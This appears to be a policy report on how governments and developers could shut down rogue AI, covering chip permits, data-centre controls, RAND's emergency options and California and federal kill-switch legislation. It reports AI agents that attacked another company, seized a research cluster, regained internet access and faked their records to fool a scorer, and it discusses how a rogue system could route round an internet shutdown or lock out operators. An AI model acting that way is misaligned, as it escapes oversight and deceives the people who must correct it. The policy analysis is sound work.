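In the July attack, OpenAI's agents took 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access in several clusters of machines. If their chips had received 12-hour permits just as that command ran, the permits would have expired about an hour before the agents gained that access. The issuer would have had those 12 hours to detect the attack and decide not to renew the permits, whereas OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack.

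Petrie recommends permits that last long enough, for example several days, for staff to restore communication by another route. In an emergency, staff could carry the requests and permits by hand on storage devices. Permits of that length seem well suited to stolen or smuggled chips, where a few days' delay rarely matters, but they expire too slowly to stop an attack in progress.

The "days" are also approximate, because the allowance counts operations. A permit that lasts 30 days at full speed lasts 60 at half speed, so an operator who expected a refusal could stretch the remaining allowance by doing less work. The issuer would also have to refuse early renewals, because each permit adds to any unused allowance. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a power cut while the permit service was down would leave the chip unusable, even if its permit had weeks left.

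*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a softer version, in which chips drop to a reduced capacity when a permit expires. A hospital's software could then keep running slowly through an outage, but so could a rogue system. Combining long permits with a remote disable command looks better for emergencies. Connected chips would stop at once, and anyone who disconnected a chip to avoid the command would lose the use of it when the permit expired. However, attackers would have two mechanisms to target.

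### What exists and what is only a design

Petrie proposes the embedded switch for future chips, and the leading chip designers would have to cooperate to build it. His earlier scheme, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), needs no new hardware because it puts the permit check in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Existing chips could support this within a year if they can verify their firmware, block reinstallation of older versions and store data securely. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three.

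That makes the firmware version feasible, but the manufacturer would still have to write and install it. It is also easier to defeat, because a skilled attacker with physical access could target a single point of failure. Such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips, so the scheme could still stop a smuggler without a state's resources.

Neither version would quickly cover the chips already in use. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip had a switch from a certain date, chips with switches would provide half the total computing power after ten months and three quarters after twenty. But the old chips would still have roughly as much computing power as they did on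 the starting date, and a developer could avoid the switch by buying them.

A firmware update could reach some of these chips, but only if their owners installed it, and owners with something to hide would have a strong reason not to.

### Nvidia's objection and the problem of keys

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, rejects the idea of building kill switches into them. It published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. The summons gave Nvidia a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its security argument still deserves an answer.

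Reber argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centres, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could do enormous damage. He also rejects the comparison with a phone that its owner can wipe remotely, because the owner chooses that feature and controls it. He says a kill switch is more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

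Reber objects partly to secret controls that work without the user's knowledge, but a permit system would be public and the buyer would know about it. A law could also exempt medical scanners and cover only the chips sold for AI data centres. The parking brake objection still applies, because the owner of a permit-controlled chip depends on somebody else's continuing approval, and so does everyone who relies on that owner's services.

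The single point of failure also moves from the chip to the issuer's keys rather than disappearing. Thieves who copied the keys could sign unlimited permits, so the off switch would no longer restrain them. If saboteurs destroyed every copy, no chip could ever get another permit. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in different places to prevent permanent loss, and using separate keys for separate batches of chips so that one theft does not unlock them all.

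Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each permit. If five institutions each held a key and any three had to sign, a thief would need to steal three keys to forge a permit. Stopping the chips would also require three institutions to refuse, because if only two refused, the other three could still sign. Requiring all five signatures would make forgery harder, but any one institution could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign or losing its key. Petrie does not specify who should hold the keys, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement.

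An attacker could cause disruption without the keys by flooding the permit service with traffic until the chips' permits expired. One-hour permits would make this attractive to a hostile state, since an attack lasting an afternoon could idle every chip that depended on the service. Permits lasting several days would make the attack much harder, which is the best security argument for accepting a slower stop.

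### Location checks in the Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where advanced AI chips are but has no provision for disabling them. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, report that chipmakers would have to track their processors and notify the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users. The Act is meant to prevent chips from being smuggled to China.

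As introduced in May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips covered by the act. The House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, allowed several methods. Auditors could visit the approved site and count the chips, or an American company that kept secure control of them could certify that none were missing. A chip could also exchange signals with a trusted server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres from the server.

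The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The audits and certifications need no new technology.

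The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, as reported in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Trump administration had discussed the three measures with legislators by November but had not endorsed them.

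On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from congressional leaders to attach the measures to the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the measures had changed little in the negotiations. The Chip Security Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

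The Act would give officials some of the information they need to trace chips in an emergency shutdown. They would have a better record of where exported chips were and whom to call about them, but not of what each chip was running. Because the bill is about exports, it would not produce a register of chips in American data centres, where an American developer is most likely to lose control of an AI system.

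### Power over data centres

Shutting down a data centre is physically easy, but a government ordering a shutdown needs a list of sites, the legal power to instruct their operators, and people who can check that the machines have stopped. Barnett and colleagues suggest concentrating AI chips in a small number of registered data centres, with regular inspections or continuous monitoring by inspectors and tamper-resistant cameras. They rate the monitoring as ready to use, but say that concentrating the chips needs significant work because chips are already spread across many sites.

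One narrower proposal is to limit the connections between machines. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data very quickly, so slower connections could severely slow a training run while leaving smaller jobs largely unaffected. Limiting connections would do less to stop a finished model, because one copy can run on far fewer chips.

Data centres have backup generators, so an order to cut their electricity has to cover those as well as the grid supply. A large AI service can also restart its work elsewhere, so officials would have to close all its sites at once or first get the operator to turn off the automatic restart. If the operator refuses to cooperate, officials will need their own engineers.

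Even if British ministers could close any data centre in Britain, they would still need another government's help, or a way to block the traffic, to stop an attack from machines abroad.

If officials cut power to the whole cluster of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, to stop one AI system, they could also disrupt much of the internet. These data centres contain exchanges where internet companies pass traffic to one another. By one estimate, 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through them in 2016.

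### The last resorts

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. To prepare for the latter, he recommends investing in resilience now to restrict what an AI system could attack. The most drastic proposals are for the extremely costly incidents, before regaining control becomes impossible.

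Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called it "trivially easy" to stop AI in one building, has also examined how to stop a system that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options that the United States might carry out quickly and alone: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

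#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead exploding high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits below. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and much modern electronics has some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse could wreck the power grid but leave many of the AI system's computers intact, although they would need another source of electricity.

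It would also take many warheads. One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of those receive a field above three quarters of its peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might respond accordingly. Even if they did not, people would lose much of the electricity, communications and computing they needed to fight what remained of the AI system. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If officials know which sites to target, he prefers cutting the power to those sites.

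#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the whole internet and doubts that any would fully work. The law professor Thinh Nguyen was therefore too optimistic about a shutdown when calling it the only guaranteed way to stop an agent.

| Target | What the United States would have to do | How a capable AI system might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Gain control of nearly all the largest backbone companies at once, most of them probably foreign | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
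| The domain name system, which turns web addresses into numbers | Take over the 12 organisations that run the 13 root servers; nine are American | Use the numbers directly, or stored copies of the directory |
| Exchanges and undersea cables | Disable the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables | Use satellites, private cables and the remaining exchanges |

The domain name system looks like the easiest target, because the other three organisations are in allied countries: Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many computers keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only about a day after a shutdown. The shutdown would also mainly affect people, who use names because they are easier to remember than numbers, while software can use the numbers directly.

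Physically disconnecting the busiest exchanges could disrupt most internet traffic, which would at least slow a system trying to copy large weight files between continents. But there are more than 1,500 exchanges and 600 active or planned undersea cables, and Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time.

All three methods would at best contain the system. People would then have to remove it from infected machines while coordinating without the internet. Banks, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies would also be disrupted. Vermeer expects significant harm to people's well-being, and massive economic harm if nobody has prepared for the shutdown.

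#### AI against AI

The remaining option is to release software that fights the rogue system. One version, which Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the rogue system's copies and delete them. Either would have to break into computers around the world, including many owned by people with no part in the crisis.

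A hunter must be capable enough to defeat an adversary that adapts, yet remain under human control. Vermeer warns that these requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it lose. The hunter might have a large advantage in computing power, since it could have entire data centres to itself while the rogue system would run only on machines it could hijack. Digital vermin should ideally have their own kill switch so that people can remove them afterwards, but the rogue system might find and use it.

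A milder approach is to place text where an agent will read it, in the hope that the agent will stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, by Lee, Kim and Park, introduces a test called KILLBENCH. The paper reports that such messages stop other people's agents only some of the time, that success depends heavily on the model, and that the messages also stop harmless agents.

Vermeer rates specialised AI as more likely to work than the pulse or the internet shutdown, but calls it highly speculative. He suggests that governments might use the options in layers, with hunter AIs first, then internet restrictions, and the pulse only if everything else had failed. The order matters because a hunter cannot spread across a disconnected internet, and it loses its own data centres if the pulse works as intended.

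#### What governments could prepare

The study excludes local measures and anything that requires long negotiations with other countries. Vermeer argues that preparation would make many of these feasible. If governments had agreed beforehand on who would cut which connections and close which data centres, they could act together in a crisis and cause far less damage than a global pulse or internet shutdown would. He also concludes that, without dependable tools for stopping a system that has spread worldwide, it is most important to prevent that spread.

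Governments would still have to work out what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack before shaping an international response. A president who mistook a rogue system for a Chinese operation might threaten China when he needed its help to switch off the machines.

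## California's shutdown requirement from the 2024 veto to the 2026 proposals

Most of the hardware measures would take years to build or need other governments to agree. A legislature can act sooner by requiring developers in its jurisdiction to prepare their own off switches. California's legislature passed such a requirement in August 2024 in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. In November 2026 his administration published a plan that revives much of the bill and would also let state officials order a shutdown themselves, which the bill did not.

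### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A covered model that was fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, counted as a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the calculation figures every year, but the dollar figures would only have risen with inflation.

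Before training such a model, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". That meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives, such as copies and modified versions. The duty covered the model and its derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer".

Starting the duty before training was a good choice. Most of the July 2026 attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty that began at release would not have covered that model. "Promptly" is vague, but OpenAI took nine days to find and stop every version of the model and would have had trouble calling that prompt.

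The bill would have let developers set the conditions for a full shutdown and required them to publish those conditions in a safety protocol. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but California's attorney general could have asked a court to order one. The attorney general could also have sought a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model.

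The bill also required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not say how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model running. To weigh that risk, a developer would need to know which of its customers run hospitals or power networks. The requirement might therefore have led developers to keep the kind of customer records that Anthropic lacked in June 2026. Such records would also make narrower shutdowns possible.

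Companies that rent out computing clusters also had a shutdown duty if the cluster was capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second, which at full theoretical speed could reach the training threshold in about twelve days. The operator had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. The operator could then have stopped the work if the developer refused or was too slow.

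### Critical harm and the harms nobody listed

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with limited human supervision, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a person;
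- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The last item on the list could cover an unanticipated harm, such as trading agents emptying a bank, but a developer cannot know in advance what a court will accept as comparable. This uncertainty hardly affects the shutdown duty, because the developer builds the same switch whatever the harm. It matters more for the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because a company could have held back a useful model for fear of a harm that nobody had described.

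### Copies that nobody can recall

The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. This limit matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall published weights. If the requirement had covered every copy, developers could have complied only by never publishing the weights. The limit let them publish and still comply, but it left the published copies outside the shutdown requirement.

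SB 1047 also put pressure on open release. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm, so anyone planning to publish weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with them. Read literally, its definition of a derivative oddly leaves out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although cheap fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

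Critics feared that the bill would stifle innovation and crush the open-source AI community, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. A developer that might be held responsible for other people's misuse has a reason to stop publishing its models. Researchers and small companies would then lose models they can inspect, change and run without anyone's permission. Hugging Face depended on such a model in July 2026, when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its investigation of the attack.

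The opposing argument is that precautions have to come before a model is published, because nobody can recall every copy afterwards. This seems right for models that could do $500 million of damage, and the bill required only reasonable care, not a guarantee. But it is a weak reason to burden the publisher of a model that adds nothing to what an attacker already has.

How much the exemption for published copies reduces safety depends on how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones. Anthropic's tests after the June order provide some evidence. Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the examples in Amazon's report. At least for that task, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to a model that no American company could turn off.

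When open models lag behind a closed model, shutting down the closed model gives defenders roughly as much time as the open ones need to catch up. Discouraging California developers from publishing open models would lengthen that time only if developers elsewhere also held back, and California has little practical ability to enforce a statute against a developer in China.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

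Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. But he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security while holding back useful innovation. He also wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving.

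So far, model size has been a better guide to danger than Newsom suggested. The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models very probably exceed both of the bill's thresholds. But large developers may be more likely to discover and disclose incidents, so this record could undercount those at smaller developers.

Newsom's objection to using size as a measure may become stronger with time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which he commissioned after the veto, describes a shift towards "inference scaling", in which a model gets better results by spending longer on each problem. The bill's thresholds counted only the computing power used in training. Equally dangerous models would also have dropped below the bill's minimum training cost of $100 million as training became cheaper, and only the legislature could have lowered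 that minimum. Despite his objection, the law Newsom signed in 2025 uses the bill's figure of 10²⁶ calculations.

The July attack partly supports Newsom's warning about false security, because a developer could have passed an audit of its shutdown capability and still not noticed what its agents were doing. But the veto did not give the public better protection. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits starting in January 2026, and an auditor might have discovered that OpenAI had no reliable way to find and halt tests across the company.

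The evidence Newsom wanted arrived within nine months, in the working group's 2025 report. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent opponent of SB 1047. TIME reports that the group found rapid progress since the veto and new evidence that models could lie strategically. The group called this behaviour "currently benign" but thought it might foreshadow harm, and warned that the opportunity to set up effective governance might not last.

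Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* criticises the timing of the governor's report. The report came out more than halfway through the year's legislative session and had nothing substantial on liability, so bills to make AI companies pay for harm would probably stall until at least 2026.

The evidence a legislator should demand depends on what the law would do. A law that keeps a useful model off the market needs strong evidence, because the public loses the model's benefits even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Requiring an off switch needs much weaker evidence, because a switch that is never used takes its developer only some engineering and regular tests. Newsom could have asked the legislature to send back the shutdown requirement as a separate bill.

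### SB 53 and the incidents it missed

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. According to the governor's office, the law lets AI companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers and provides for civil penalties. The governor's office also promised yearly recommendations for updating the law (Governor of California, 2025). Large developers must publish the procedures they use to assess and manage catastrophic risk, but the law does not require them to have a shutdown capability.

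Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pointed out the gap within two months. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no emergency response, so a government that learned of a catastrophic risk through the required disclosures would have no new power to act on it. ARI was less worried about California, whose legislators pass hundreds of bills a year and could fix the law later, than about Congress copying the law.

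The law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The definition of a reportable incident was a bigger problem than the deadline. CalMatters reports that the law mostly covers incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries and nothing close to that much damage.

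*California SB 53* (2025) lists "loss of control" among the dangers that justified the law, but its reporting rule counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. Another kind of reportable incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of July's agents faked their own records, so a lawyer could argue that this provision applied. OpenAI could reply that the deception was aimed at an automatic scorer and did not make a catastrophe more likely.

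The word "single" creates another gap. If agents broke into twenty companies and did $100 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single event would reach the threshold. SB 1047 counted a "series of cyberattacks" together, at least when they hit critical infrastructure.

The deadline would still have mattered if the law had covered what happened at OpenAI. On 5 July 2026 the company's investigators found that someone or something had taken control of an internal service. Suppose they had recognised this as a reportable loss of control that day:

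| Deadline | Report due | What was happening at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours, as the state proposed in November 2026 | 7 July | Cyber tests resumed |
| 72 hours, as in SB 1047 | 8 July | Agents regained internet access |
| 15 days, as in SB 53 | 20 July | Staff identified OpenAI's agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face |

Either of the shorter deadlines would have required a report to state officials at least three days before the attack began on 11 July. SB 53's deadline would have fallen a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off. The supposition is generous, though, because OpenAI's leaders say they did not yet understand what the agents were doing. SB 1047 also had its own condition that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI might have disputed that it did.

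### The November report

Newsom signed his order on 18 September 2026, after the hackings became public. The order did not itself require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It told two state agencies to recommend legal changes by 16 November, including a kill switch, outside evaluators at AI companies and reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Wiener welcomed the return of his 2024 framework.

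The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report that the state's Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They include two former White House officials and specialists in law and technology policy.

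| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | The November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down | Required before training | Not required | Developers must demonstrate it |
| Who can order a stop | The developer; a court at the attorney general's request | No state official | State officials, with court review |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe |
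| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Continuing assessment by licensed organisations |

Under the proposals, a developer would have to show that it can contain its model. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would work with their cloud providers on a plan for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test the plan regularly and check whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

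The developer would remain responsible for stopping its own system. CalMatters reports that the state could use its power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, and Al Bayan adds cases in which the company cannot contain it.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how an order would work:

1. **Trigger.** Officials have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of a system.
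2. **Order.** They choose the least restrictive measure that will remove the threat, and it takes effect immediately.
3. **Challenge.** The developer can go to court and ask for a temporary injunction, but it must obey in the meantime.
4. **End.** Officials withdraw the order when the imminent danger has passed.
5. **Review.** The Office of Emergency Services investigates, identifies lessons and updates its safety guidance.

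The June order against Anthropic had almost none of this. The least-restrictive rule would have required officials to consider a narrower measure before they cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. But officials can choose a narrower measure only if the developer has built it, so the required demonstrations should include partial stops as well as full ones.

### When a threat counts as imminent

Requiring an imminent threat protects companies from orders based on vague fears. In the week Newsom presented the report, a Microsoft outage and a failure that briefly closed US airspace set off public speculation about AI and cyberattacks. Federal officials said the failures were unrelated technical faults, and the transportation secretary traced the airspace closure to two newly installed routers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Without a requirement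 for compelling evidence, an official might have acted on suspicion alone and switched off a widely used model, causing another outage.

Requiring compelling evidence can delay a shutdown order, because officials may not have such evidence of a quiet attack until the damage is permanent. They may also have to wait for the developer to refuse or fail. The state would depend on the developer to detect most dangers. To reduce this dependence, the report proposes faster incident reports, licensed evaluators who must give the state their unedited findings, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees.

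In the July case, the provision on loss of control would probably have mattered more than the one on catastrophe. An attack on a software platform is serious but would be hard to call an imminent catastrophe. The agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, however, looks like a serious risk of losing control. OpenAI began stopping the agents that day, so the state would have had no reason to intervene unless the company had stopped too little. An official with access to the records could still have pressed the company to finish the shutdown sooner.

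Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, is one of the dangers that may never look imminent, and the report treats it separately. A company could gradually hand over its research to AI systems without any single day's work justifying an emergency order. The proposals would therefore allow the state to cap the practice, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

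A cap would be harder to define than a shutdown. An engineer who uses an AI model to write training software is already using AI to build AI, so somebody would have to decide how much human direction is enough. Computing power is measurable, but companies could relabel automated research as ordinary testing or move the work to another state.

### Objections to the proposals

Al Bayan reports that the document acknowledges that open-weight models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. A state order would therefore reach OpenAI's hosted models but miss an open-weight model of similar ability. The power would still have some use, since most of the harm in July came from a model that existed only on OpenAI's machines. The report also treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

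Auditors may be too friendly to the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of METR, which helped investigate the July attack, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the work continues. The report proposes revocable licences for auditors and suggests considering whether the state should assign auditors to companies. State assignment looks more important, because an auditor's income would no longer depend on pleasing the company.

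California took its first steps toward licensing AI auditors in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as auditors that the state has designated for their demonstrated expertise. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

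The report covers only catastrophic risk, leaving out automated discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. CalMatters quotes no promise to add them. The report's authors reply that a system of licensed auditors would make those harms easier to assess later. This seems plausible for discrimination, which an auditor can test for, but much less so for job losses, which result from how employers use a model.

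Industry's early response was mild. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation, but he did not specifically endorse the shutdown power. Cuéllar had helped lead the 2025 working group, so he had supported outside evaluation before he spoke for a developer.

### The position in December 2026

The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them, and California still has no authority to order an AI model to be shut down. State legislators had questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for comprehensive safeguards, according to Leathley (2026) in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. But they could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

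Newsom's administration had drafted legislation by 26 November and was asking legislators to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena (2026), *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. If the 30 days run from that report, legislators have less than three weeks after their return, which is very little time to settle who issues an order, what evidence counts as compelling and how soon a judge must hear the developer.

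Wolffe (2026) reported on 2 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that Newsom was also planning an executive order to help state agencies implement the new rules faster once they become law. Such an order could have agencies recruit staff and draft procedures in advance, but only the legislature can give them the shutdown power.

Newsom's term is nearly over, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Wiener will not be in the state senate to write the bill this time, because voters elected him in November to the US House of Representatives, where he has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation.

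## The AI Kill Switch Act and the other federal bills of 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed proposal for shutdown legislation in Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The next Congress, which Scott Wiener will join as a House member, would then have to start again. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation, so its wording is a likely starting point for later bills.

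Lieu's published copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a draft printed on 13 July, before Hugging Face or OpenAI had disclosed the attack. The drafters almost certainly didn't know about the attack when they wrote it, which may explain why the text fits the attack so badly. The timing also counts against the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". Perez's account of the bill as introduced matches the draft on its main provisions.

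### Which companies and systems it covers

The duties apply to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through a programming interface or a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in combined revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Because the bill prices all computing at cloud rates, a company cannot stay below this threshold by using its own cheaper chips. Anyone who runs a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

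*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes duties for developers, but under the draft those duties depend on who operates the system. A cloud company that resells another firm's model, as Amazon Web Services does with Anthropic's, could therefore have the same duties as the developer if it earned enough from the model.

The revenue condition leaves out a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model and sells nothing. It probably also leaves out a developer that only publishes model weights, since a download may not count as a hosted service and brings in little money.

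The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends networks, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. It would weigh the burden on small businesses, the models' relevance to national security and the way developers release their weights. These updates would avoid the weakness of SB 1047's fixed dollar thresholds, but officials could also use them to greatly widen or narrow the law without a vote in Congress. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* adds that CISA would decide which incidents count, but the draft bill does not include incidents among the definitions CISA must update.

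### What a company must be able to switch off

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules on shutdown capability, which is very little time for a federal regulation. Under those rules, each company would have to be able to:

- stop inference with the system;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security considers a risk;
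- shut the system down.

On the day Lieu introduced the bill, Rasser (2026) called for intermediate measures in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The draft describes several. A company could slow the model, limit its users' access or its computing power, or disable a single capability. It could also move work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, much as Anthropic now sends blocked Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

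However, CISA would only have to *consider* requiring these graduated measures. Lieu's office says the bill would require developers to be able to throttle a system, but throttling is not among the four mandatory capabilities. If CISA left it out, a company could comply by being able to suspend individual accounts and cut off all users. The company might then have no way to disable only a model's hacking skills if an official wanted that.

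The draft does not define "shut down" either, although SB 1047 did, so it is unclear whether a company must also stop every saved version of a model, which took OpenAI nine days in July. The draft also does not require companies to test their switches. Within 180 days, CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, opens with an AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A company whose kill switch relied on those passwords could comply with the draft and still be unable to stop the system. Perez argues that the mechanism for stopping an agent should work independently of it, and so should the mechanism for checking that a stop command is genuine. Without that check, anyone who can imitate an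 official can take the system offline. The draft requires neither mechanism to be independent, though CISA might add both requirements in its rules.

### The four kinds of covered incident

Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident". The draft lists four, and each counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
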